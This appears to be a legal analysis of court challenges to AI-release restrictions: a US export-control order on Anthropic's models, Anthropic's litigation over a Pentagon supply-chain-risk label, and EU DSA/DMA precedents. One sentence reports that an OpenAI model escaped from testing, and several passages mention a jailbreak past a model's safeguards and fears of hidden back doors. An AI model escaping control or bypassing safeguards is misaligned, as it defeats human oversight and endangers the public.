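Anthropic was willing to sue the government, and was already doing so over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. But challenging the June order would have been awkward, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. Anthropic objected to how the government had used this power, and wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It could have sued on that ground, but it could not easily have argued that every release restriction is unconstitutional.

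OpenAI had received only a request, so it had no formal decision to challenge. Refusing would have been risky after the order restricting Anthropic's models. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Informal government pressure can be illegal. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, because the distributors had good reason to read the lists as threats. OpenAI might have made a similar claim about Lutnick's call, but it would have had to prove that the call was a threat and persuade a court that releasing a model is speech. OpenAI had also publicly called the delay voluntary, which would have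 weakened its case.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a license. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter cited a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, because the order covered nationals of every foreign country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

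Export law applies easily to a model's weights. Sending them abroad is an export, and showing them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights; they send prompts to the company's servers and get answers back. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access from abroad, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

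Commerce could reply that access lets rivals copy a model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, ordinary use of a chatbot is not a release just because a rival might distill the model.

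The government would have a stronger argument if it claimed only that some of the models' answers are controlled exports. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that explained how to build a missile guidance system could qualify. An analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that this holds whether a person or an AI wrote the answer. However, Commerce restricted the models themselves and did not identify any particular kind of answer. To justify a ban on all foreign use, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers, and this was what the two sides disagreed about.

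### What a court may review

A company that thinks an agency has made a factual mistake would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside an arbitrary decision. Anthropic would have had a promising claim, because it is hard to justify banning Fable for something that weaker public models also do. But Congress exempted decisions under ECRA from the APA's rules on public comment and judicial review, so Anthropic has no obvious way to make its best argument in court.

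A developer can still claim that the agency exceeded its statute, but such claims are hard to win. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected one from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor. The company failed to show, as it had to, that Commerce had violated a clear and specific command in the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

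The argument that remote use is not an export may fall short of this standard, because Commerce can offer an arguable reading of the law. A developer might do better with an argument about procedure. The ECRA provision cited in the letter applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include public comment. Kessler told Congress that the letter itself had no interagency review and did not need one. If the government had never put this kind of model through the identification process, a developer could argue that Commerce skipped the step its power depends on. Commerce would answer that the same provision expressly allows it to tell a company that a license is required, and that its regulations separately authorize such letters.

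Courts can also hear constitutional claims, because they assume that Congress has not barred them unless it says so clearly. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic had a similar complaint. It said the letter gave no details and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Winning on this ground would probably have got Anthropic an explanation and a hearing, but not necessarily an end to the restrictions.

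The only reported suit against the order came from an Anthropic customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order applied to them directly, and the company called the harm "existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and a separate sanctions law and had violated the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The exemption would be an obstacle to the APA claim.

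Commerce lifted the order a week later, which removed Legion's immediate problem, and no ruling seems to have followed. Courts normally dismiss a case once the dispute is over. But in a 2024 case about the no-fly list, the Supreme Court held that the government cannot end a suit simply by stopping the challenged conduct if it might start again. Kessler's remark about the bureau's tools would help Legion argue that it might.

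### Encryption code as speech

A developer could also argue that the order was a prior restraint, an official act that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, even in matters of national security. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Licensing systems for speech raise the same concern, so under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the censor must decide quickly, go promptly to court and prove its case there.

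In the 1990s the US government treated publishing encryption software online as an export and required a license for it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code for an encryption method he had invented. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, some applications had no firm deadline, and applicants could not get a court to review a refusal. Later that year the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its rules, and the court never issued a decision on the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

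Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. But code also makes computers do things, so the court called for intermediate scrutiny, under which national security can outweigh the programmer's interest. The government would still have to show that the harm was real, not conjectural. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules on encryption met that standard, because the government had since changed them.

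The Fable order had much the same faults as the rules in *Bernstein*. Commerce gave Anthropic no standard to meet and no end date for the restriction, and the APA exemption left little for a court to review. It is harder to say whether Anthropic was trying to express anything. Bernstein wanted to publish code for other people to read, and the panel limited its ruling to source code. Anthropic keeps its weights secret, and few people could learn anything by reading billions of numbers. It sells answers, and xAI's suit against Colorado left open whether these are speech.

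A developer that releases its weights for anyone to study and modify would have a better claim. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. The Harvard essay argues that Anthropic could plausibly use this exemption for Fable too, although that seems doubtful because the model never left the company's control.

### How far *TikTok v. Garland* helps the government

In 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it by January 19, 2025. TikTok argued that the law would silence a platform with 170 million American users. Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They used intermediate scrutiny because one of the government's reasons, keeping China from collecting Americans'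 data, was unrelated to what people said on the app, and they thought Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone.

The Court deferred heavily to Congress's predictions. TikTok said China was unlikely to force it to hand over the data. The Court answered that lawmakers often have to act on inferences about the future without complete evidence, especially on national security. Other apps collect similar data, but Congress could single out TikTok because of its size and its link to a foreign adversary. TikTok suggested alternatives such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to use the least restrictive means.

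Much of this would help Commerce, which would say its concern is what a model can do to a computer network, not any opinion the model expresses. If a court agreed, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and Commerce would not need to show that anyone had used Fable in an attack. Anthropic's tests of rival models would also count for less, because under *TikTok* the government may address a problem one part at a time.

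But the government would still have to explain what set Anthropic's models apart. This is easy for Mythos, which Anthropic itself describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It is harder for Fable, because Anthropic designed Fable's safeguards to block those abilities and the reported bypass exposed only abilities that weaker models already had.

Congress also passed the TikTok law with support from both parties after hearings and briefings, gave ByteDance time to sell, and provided for a challenge in court. The Fable order, by contrast, was a letter from one department, sent three days after release. Courts defer to the executive on national security as well, but a judge reviewing the order would have much less of a record to defer to.

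*TikTok* offers little guidance on secret evidence because the Supreme Court relied only on the public record, not on the classified material that the government had filed and TikTok's lawyers could not see. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad of this, because secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns.

This could matter a lot under the new framework because its benchmark is classified. If the government withheld a model because of its score, a judge could read the results in private, as courts sometimes do in security cases, but the developer could not contest a test it had never seen. The developer would also struggle to show that existing models score just as well, which is how Anthropic answered the Amazon report. Giving the results to company lawyers with security clearances would solve part of this problem.

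### A letter or a licensing act

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says the United States now has an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. If Congress created a formal one, a developer would have different grounds for a challenge.

| | The June 2026 letter | A licensing act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Anthropic only | All that meet the act's threshold |
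| Authority | A disputed reading of export law | The act itself |
| Test for release | None published | Set by the act or by rules under it |
| Review in court | Mostly constitutional claims | Congress could allow review of the evidence |

An act would largely remove the claim that the agency had no power to hold a model back. But developers would know the test in advance and, unless Congress repeated the APA exemption, could challenge a refusal on the facts. They could also still bring speech claims. If courts treated a model's release as speech, the act would need the safeguards from *Freedman*, including short deadlines and quick access to a judge. A vague act might be easier to attack than a letter to one company, because a developer could challenge the whole system before applying for a license, while a letter can be withdrawn as soon as the two sides make a deal.

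Congress could also pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would strengthen the government's claim that remote use falls under export law but would not say when a model is too dangerous to release. Representatives Ted Lieu (a Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (a Republican) introduced a more direct bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July after an OpenAI model escaped from testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

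The administration has a practical reason to prefer letters, which are fast. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But an act could keep that speed by letting an agency suspend a model at once, with the suspension lapsing unless a judge extended it. Temporary restraining orders in federal court already work this way. When a judge issues one without hearing the other side, it normally lasts up to 14 days, which is less time than Fable was offline.

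## Anthropic against the Pentagon: how far courts defer on national security

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but it had been fighting the Pentagon in court since March over a different measure. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on the military's use of its model, Claude. Although the label was not a safety rule, the dispute matters for frontier rules because it has produced the fullest US court record of a developer contesting a measure that the government justified by national security. Two courts considered largely the same facts and reached opposite results.

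### The two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms governing the Pentagon's use of Claude prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

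On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 4, Anthropic received two letters, each designating it a supply chain risk under a different statute.

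### Two statutes and two courts

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| The risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | That "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
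| Notice to the supplier | None in the statute | Before the decision, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to a section 4713 designation, so Anthropic could not bring all its claims in one case. On March 9 it sued in San Francisco over the section 3252 designation and the social media orders, and petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the section 4713 designation.

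### The case for each side

The government's case rested mainly on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He wrote that an AI model is a black box and that its maker could build in biases or back doors. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow principles the company wrote, and in 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to Michael, Anthropic had also suggested that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. When an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation, the Pentagon began to doubt that the model would work when needed.

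Government lawyers argued that courts should defer to the military's predictions about such risks. They said ordinary contracting powers would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. They also denied that speech had anything to do with the designation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, but the government acted only when the company refused the contract term, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic criticized it in public.

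Anthropic answered that once it delivers a model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude, not the government one, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the military operation.

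Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), it objected that Hegseth used a statute aimed at hostile saboteurs to punish an American firm for its public statements and negotiating positions. It argued that he could have declined to buy Claude, excluded it from fewer contracts or added operational controls, and that he should first have shown the company the evidence and let it reply.

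### An injunction in San Francisco, none in Washington

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, finding that Anthropic was likely to win on three grounds. According to Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), she wrote that the orders appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation". She also found it likely that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no meaningful notice, and that it had violated the APA, because section 3252 does not allow the Pentagon to designate a domestic vendor a supply chain risk merely for criticizing it. The injunction still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by lawful means.

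On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, but it found no proof that the dispute had chilled the company's speech. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". It agreed to hear the case quickly but did not say which side was likely to win.

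Judge Lin based her injunction largely on the strength of Anthropic's claims, while the D.C. Circuit decided on the balance of hardships alone. A developer that challenges a security measure in wartime could therefore be denied temporary relief even if its legal arguments are good.

### Judge Lin's final ruling

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on the same three grounds, but this time the court had the government's full record.

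A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Lin had unusually direct evidence of motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his post, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The record contained no supply chain concern from before the dispute became public.

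The government's conduct also undermined its explanation. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. The government said in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of its contract. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have prevented the designation, which made it hard to argue that the company's refusal alone had caused it.

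On **due process**, Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier. In that case, the Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese technology firm, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that before applying such a label, the government must notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it respond, unless there is real urgency. Lin saw no urgency in Anthropic's case. She also thought that notice could have changed the outcome, because Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and the company could easily have explained why it could not.

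The third ground was the APA, which requires an agency to stay within its statute, follow the required steps and avoid "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. A decision is arbitrary and capricious if the agency relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible. Lin read section 3252 as covering secret sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over a contract. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing showed that anyone had considered one. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

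The government's reasons changed during the case. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the danger of future updates. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext.

Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action or had not taken part.

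### The D.C. Circuit sides with the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had heard argument on May 19. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". On September 25, the panel upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting.

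In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas rejected the claim that the Pentagon's decision was arbitrary and found "ample support" for it. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over the military operation had then left the Pentagon unsure what Claude would do.

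The due process claim failed because the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair chance to object. The retaliation claim failed because, in the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant a rehearing. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full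 court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

Both rulings stand for now. Michael said that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" despite Lin's ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. That is true under section 4713, but Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. The government was expected to appeal her decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. The Ninth Circuit had paused an earlier appeal, over the March injunction, to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and does not appear to have ruled since.

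### Why the courts disagreed

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its own product. The D.C. Circuit majority considered a different risk, that Claude might not do what the military needed. There are obvious grounds for that concern because Claude is trained to refuse some requests.

The wording of the statutes explains part of this, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary" and "manipulate" sounds less hostile than "subvert". But section 4713 also refers to sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it meant. Under the majority's reading, a safeguard that protects the public could also count against a developer that sells to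 the military, since the opinion's examples of Anthropic's restrictions include blocks on making biological and chemical weapons.

The evidence of motive also looked different in each case. Lin was reviewing orders that covered agencies with no security role and contractors' private business, and that breadth suggested punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is easier to explain as a purchasing decision. Still, Hegseth's post and Michael's memo were closely connected to both designations, and the majority's distinction between refusing a term and criticizing the government seems too simple, because Anthropic did both at once and the memo cited both.

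The courts also differed on the steps the government had to follow. Section 4713 lets an agency act first and notify the supplier afterward in an urgent case, and the majority was satisfied with a later chance to object. Lin applied the constitutional rule that the government must hold a hearing before it acts unless it proves urgency. She also refused to excuse the failure to analyze less intrusive measures as a harmless mistake, because a proper analysis might have changed Hegseth's mind.

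Both courts accepted that military judgment deserves deference. The majority treated balancing a new technology's risks as Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin wanted some "articulable basis" for the feared sabotage before she would defer. That standard requires much less than proof that the harm will happen.

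### A safety order backed by test results

Suppose Congress gives an agency the power to delay the release of dangerous models. The agency tests a new model and finds that it can break into hospital networks without human help. The agency then shows the developer the results, considers the developer's reply, explains why limiting access to trusted users would not be enough, and orders a delay.

A retaliation claim would probably fail. Most frontier developers criticize some government policy, but a developer would have to show that its criticism was a substantial reason for the order. Even a few hostile remarks by officials might not be enough. Earlier in 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim by federal employee unions against an executive order, even though a sheet of talking points accompanying the order contained hostile remarks. The order had a legitimate basis in national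 security, and the court thought the government would have issued it regardless of the unions' speech. An agency could make the same argument if it had test results to support its order.

The developer would also have a weak due process claim, since it saw the evidence and replied. If the agency instead acted before the developer could reply because the release was hours away, the agency could point to a specific emergency, which the Pentagon never did in the San Francisco case. Even if the developer won on due process, the court might not lift the order. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit sent the designation back to the Pentagon but left it in force.

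The developer would have more room to argue under the APA. It could say that the agency tested the model without its normal safeguards, ignored equally capable rivals or dismissed a narrower measure too quickly. But a court would ask only whether the agency had considered these points and given a reasonable answer. Incomplete evidence would not defeat the order, even under Lin's approach, because a successful test attack is an articulable basis for concern. If the agency had made a mistake, the court could leave the order in place while the agency corrected the mistake. The Ninth Circuit has done this when canceling a flawed decision risked blackouts.

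However, some of the deference in the D.C. Circuit's ruling might not carry over to an order that stops a company from selling to anyone. Such an order is regulation, and governments have less freedom as regulators than as customers. The Pentagon was a customer choosing what to use in its own systems during a conflict. The Supreme Court did defer to security predictions about a private business in *TikTok v. Garland*, but it was reviewing an act of Congress.

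If the agency's statute were less clear than the one imagined here, the developer's best argument would therefore be that the agency lacked legal authority. Sections 3252 and 4713 control what the government buys and uses, and neither lets an agency keep a model off the market. The government conceded in San Francisco that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic, and better evidence about Claude would not have given him that power.

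## Platform companies against the European Commission

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only since August 2026, and no developer appears to have challenged a decision yet. The nearest precedents are suits over two laws on large internet companies. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how "gatekeepers", companies that stand between many businesses and their customers, can use that position. Like the AI Act, both laws let the Commission decide which companies have the heaviest duties, demand information from them and fine them.

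### Bringing an annulment action

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets a company ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision. The company must show that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or misused its powers. It must file within two months of receiving the decision, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance.

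A company can rarely challenge a regulation directly in court, because it must show that the legislation concerns it "individually". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, defined that word in 1963 in *Plaumann*, a case brought by a German importer of clementines. The importer had to show that the measure affected it because of something that set it apart from everyone else. It failed, because anyone could start importing clementines. The same logic would apply to a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, since anyone could in principle do so. A 2009 treaty change relaxed the rule for some acts, but the Court held in 2013, in a case about a ban on seal products, that the change does not cover legislation.

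Article 277 allows the indirect route mentioned earlier, in which a developer contests a fine by challenging the provision behind it. If the court finds the provision invalid, it does not apply the provision in that case and annuls the fine.

Article 277 does not help a company that failed to challenge an earlier decision addressed to it. If the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk, the developer has to contest the designation within the time limit and cannot wait for a fine. It also cannot sue just because the Commission opens an investigation. IBM tried this in a competition case, and the Court of Justice ruled in 1981 that opening a case and sending the company objections are only preparatory steps, which the company can contest when it challenges the final decision.

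### Fighting a designation

The Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a gatekeeper in September 2023. Under the Digital Markets Act, a company that meets certain thresholds for size and users is presumed to be a gatekeeper unless it offers arguments that "manifestly call into question" the presumption. ByteDance met the thresholds but argued that most of its market value came from China, that TikTok's users also used other apps, and that TikTok was a challenger whose short-video format Meta and Alphabet had already copied.

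The General Court dismissed the case in July 2024. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), a press release on the ruling, TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram despite those copies. The judges found that the Commission had made some errors in assessing ByteDance's arguments, but none that changed the result.

ByteDance appealed, and on October 15, 2026, Advocate General Biondi advised the Court of Justice to reject the parts of the appeal that the Court had asked him to consider. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court. The main issue is how strong a company's rebuttal must be, and ByteDance wanted doubts to be enough. According to *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026), Biondi kept the General Court's standard of a "high degree of plausibility" and said that the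 company must submit all its evidence with its notification. But if a company meets the standard, the Commission must open a market investigation before it rejects the arguments.

The AI Act uses a similar design. A developer whose model crosses the computing threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue at the same time that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the courts applied Biondi's rule on timing here, the developer might have to make that case before it had finished testing the model. The AI Act is less strict in one respect, because a developer that the Commission designates on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

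Zalando, a German online fashion store, lost a case against the Commission over how to count its users. It said about 30 million people a month used the part of its site where other companies sell goods, which would have put it below the DSA's threshold. But it had estimated that figure from sales and could not tell which of its 83 million visitors had seen other sellers' products. The General Court held in September 2025 that the Commission could therefore count them all (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). An AI developer with poor records of how much computation went into a model might lose a dispute over a computation threshold for the same reason.

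Amazon challenged the DSA itself under Article 277. It argued that the rules on large platforms infringed rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, property, equal treatment, freedom of expression and the protection of confidential information. In November 2025, the General Court accepted that some of the duties interfere with these rights and can be expensive, but it upheld the rules. It said the legislature has broad discretion and had made no "manifest error" in thinking that a marketplace with over 45 million users could pose systemic risks (the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025)).

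The court in Luxembourg rejected Amazon's expression claim because it thought consumer protection justified the limit. It did not first have to decide whether the disclosure was commercial speech, a classification that can determine whether a disclosure duty survives in California. xAI's argument against publishing training data would probably do worse in Luxembourg than it has in the Ninth Circuit.

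### A win over a fee, and a fine on X

Meta and TikTok won challenges to their DSA supervision fees on procedural grounds in September 2025. The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay the Commission an annual fee for supervising them, based on their number of users. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions that billed each company. The General Court ruled that the method was an essential part of the calculation and so belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the Commission adopts under powers in the legislation and that Parliament and the member states can block.

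The victory gave Meta and TikTok little in the short term. The judges found no error in the duty to pay, so they kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Commission then appealed, so that period could not start until the appeal ended (Brandstätter, *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling*, 2025).

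A developer could use the same argument against a decision that relies on the Commission's AI guidelines. Under those guidelines, for example, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation. The AI Act does not contain that figure, so if the Commission fined a company based on it, the company could argue that such an important rule needed a proper legal act.

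X's case will be the first test of a DSA fine. The Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025, two years after it opened its investigation (Brandstätter and Tar (2025)). It found that X's paid "verified" checkmarks misled users, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to data. X sued in February 2026, accusing the Commission of investigating superficially and breaching the company's rights of defense. The US government has announced it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Governments outside the EU have no automatic right to join, so the US will have to show an interest in the result.

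| Company | Main complaint | General Court | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (DMA) | TikTok was a challenger, not an entrenched gatekeeper | Dismissed, July 2024 | Advocate General advised rejecting the appeal, October 2026 |
| Zalando (DSA) | The Commission counted too many users | Dismissed, September 2025 | Appeal pending |
| Amazon (DSA) | The rules infringe fundamental rights | Dismissed, November 2025 | Appeals by both sides pending |
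| Meta and TikTok (DSA) | The Commission used the wrong procedure to set fees | Annulled, September 2025 | Commission appealed |
| X (DSA) | The Commission investigated unfairly and misread the law | No ruling yet | Suit pending |

Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that in October 2026 the General Court also rejected a challenge by the pornography site Stripchat. He notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August. OpenAI is therefore already subject to the stricter part of the DSA, but Peers does not name it among the companies contesting their designations.

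### Why interim relief is rare

A lawsuit does not suspend the decision it challenges. A company that wants a delay must apply to the President of the General Court, who considers whether the case is serious, whether the company would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and whose interests weigh more. The first test is easier to meet than the American one, since a company need not show that it will probably win. But it must meet all three, and most applicants fail to prove the harm. Financial loss hardly ever counts unless it threatens the company's survival.

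ByteDance argued that compliance would reveal how it profiles its users. The court's President refused relief in February 2024 because the company had not shown a real risk of disclosure. The court still agreed to hear the case under its expedited procedure, partly because of the alleged harm to ByteDance's business, according to the law firm Macfarlanes.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires Amazon to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site, which Amazon said would reveal its advertisers' strategies. The President of the General Court suspended the duty in September 2023. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice reversed that order in March 2024, even though Amazon had a serious case and would probably suffer irreparable harm. A suspension could have delayed the DSA's aims for several years, and the Vice-President gave those aims more weight than Amazon's commercial interests.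 An AI developer asking to suspend a safety duty would face the same argument, and the court would be weighing its interests against the risk of deaths or a major cyberattack.

Narrow requests are more likely to succeed. In 2020 Meta challenged a demand for internal documents in a competition case. The President did not cancel the demand but required the Commission to examine sensitive personal documents in a secure data room with Meta's lawyers present. A developer worried about the theft of model weights could ask for similar protection during an evaluation.

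### How much evidence precaution needs

None of these cases tested how much scientific proof the Commission needs before it restricts a product. The leading authority on that question is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). It concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that only Pfizer produced and that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. The EU banned it in 1998 out of concern that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless.

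A Danish study in rats suggested that resistance could spread between bacteria in the gut, but nobody had shown that virginiamycin had harmed a patient. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, nevertheless upheld the ban.

The judges held that a regulator may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk that rests on conjecture. But it need not prove that the risk is real or wait for someone to get hurt, as long as the scientific data available at the time adequately support the concern. How much risk society should accept is a political choice, but measuring the risk is a job for independent experts, and a regulator that departs from their opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

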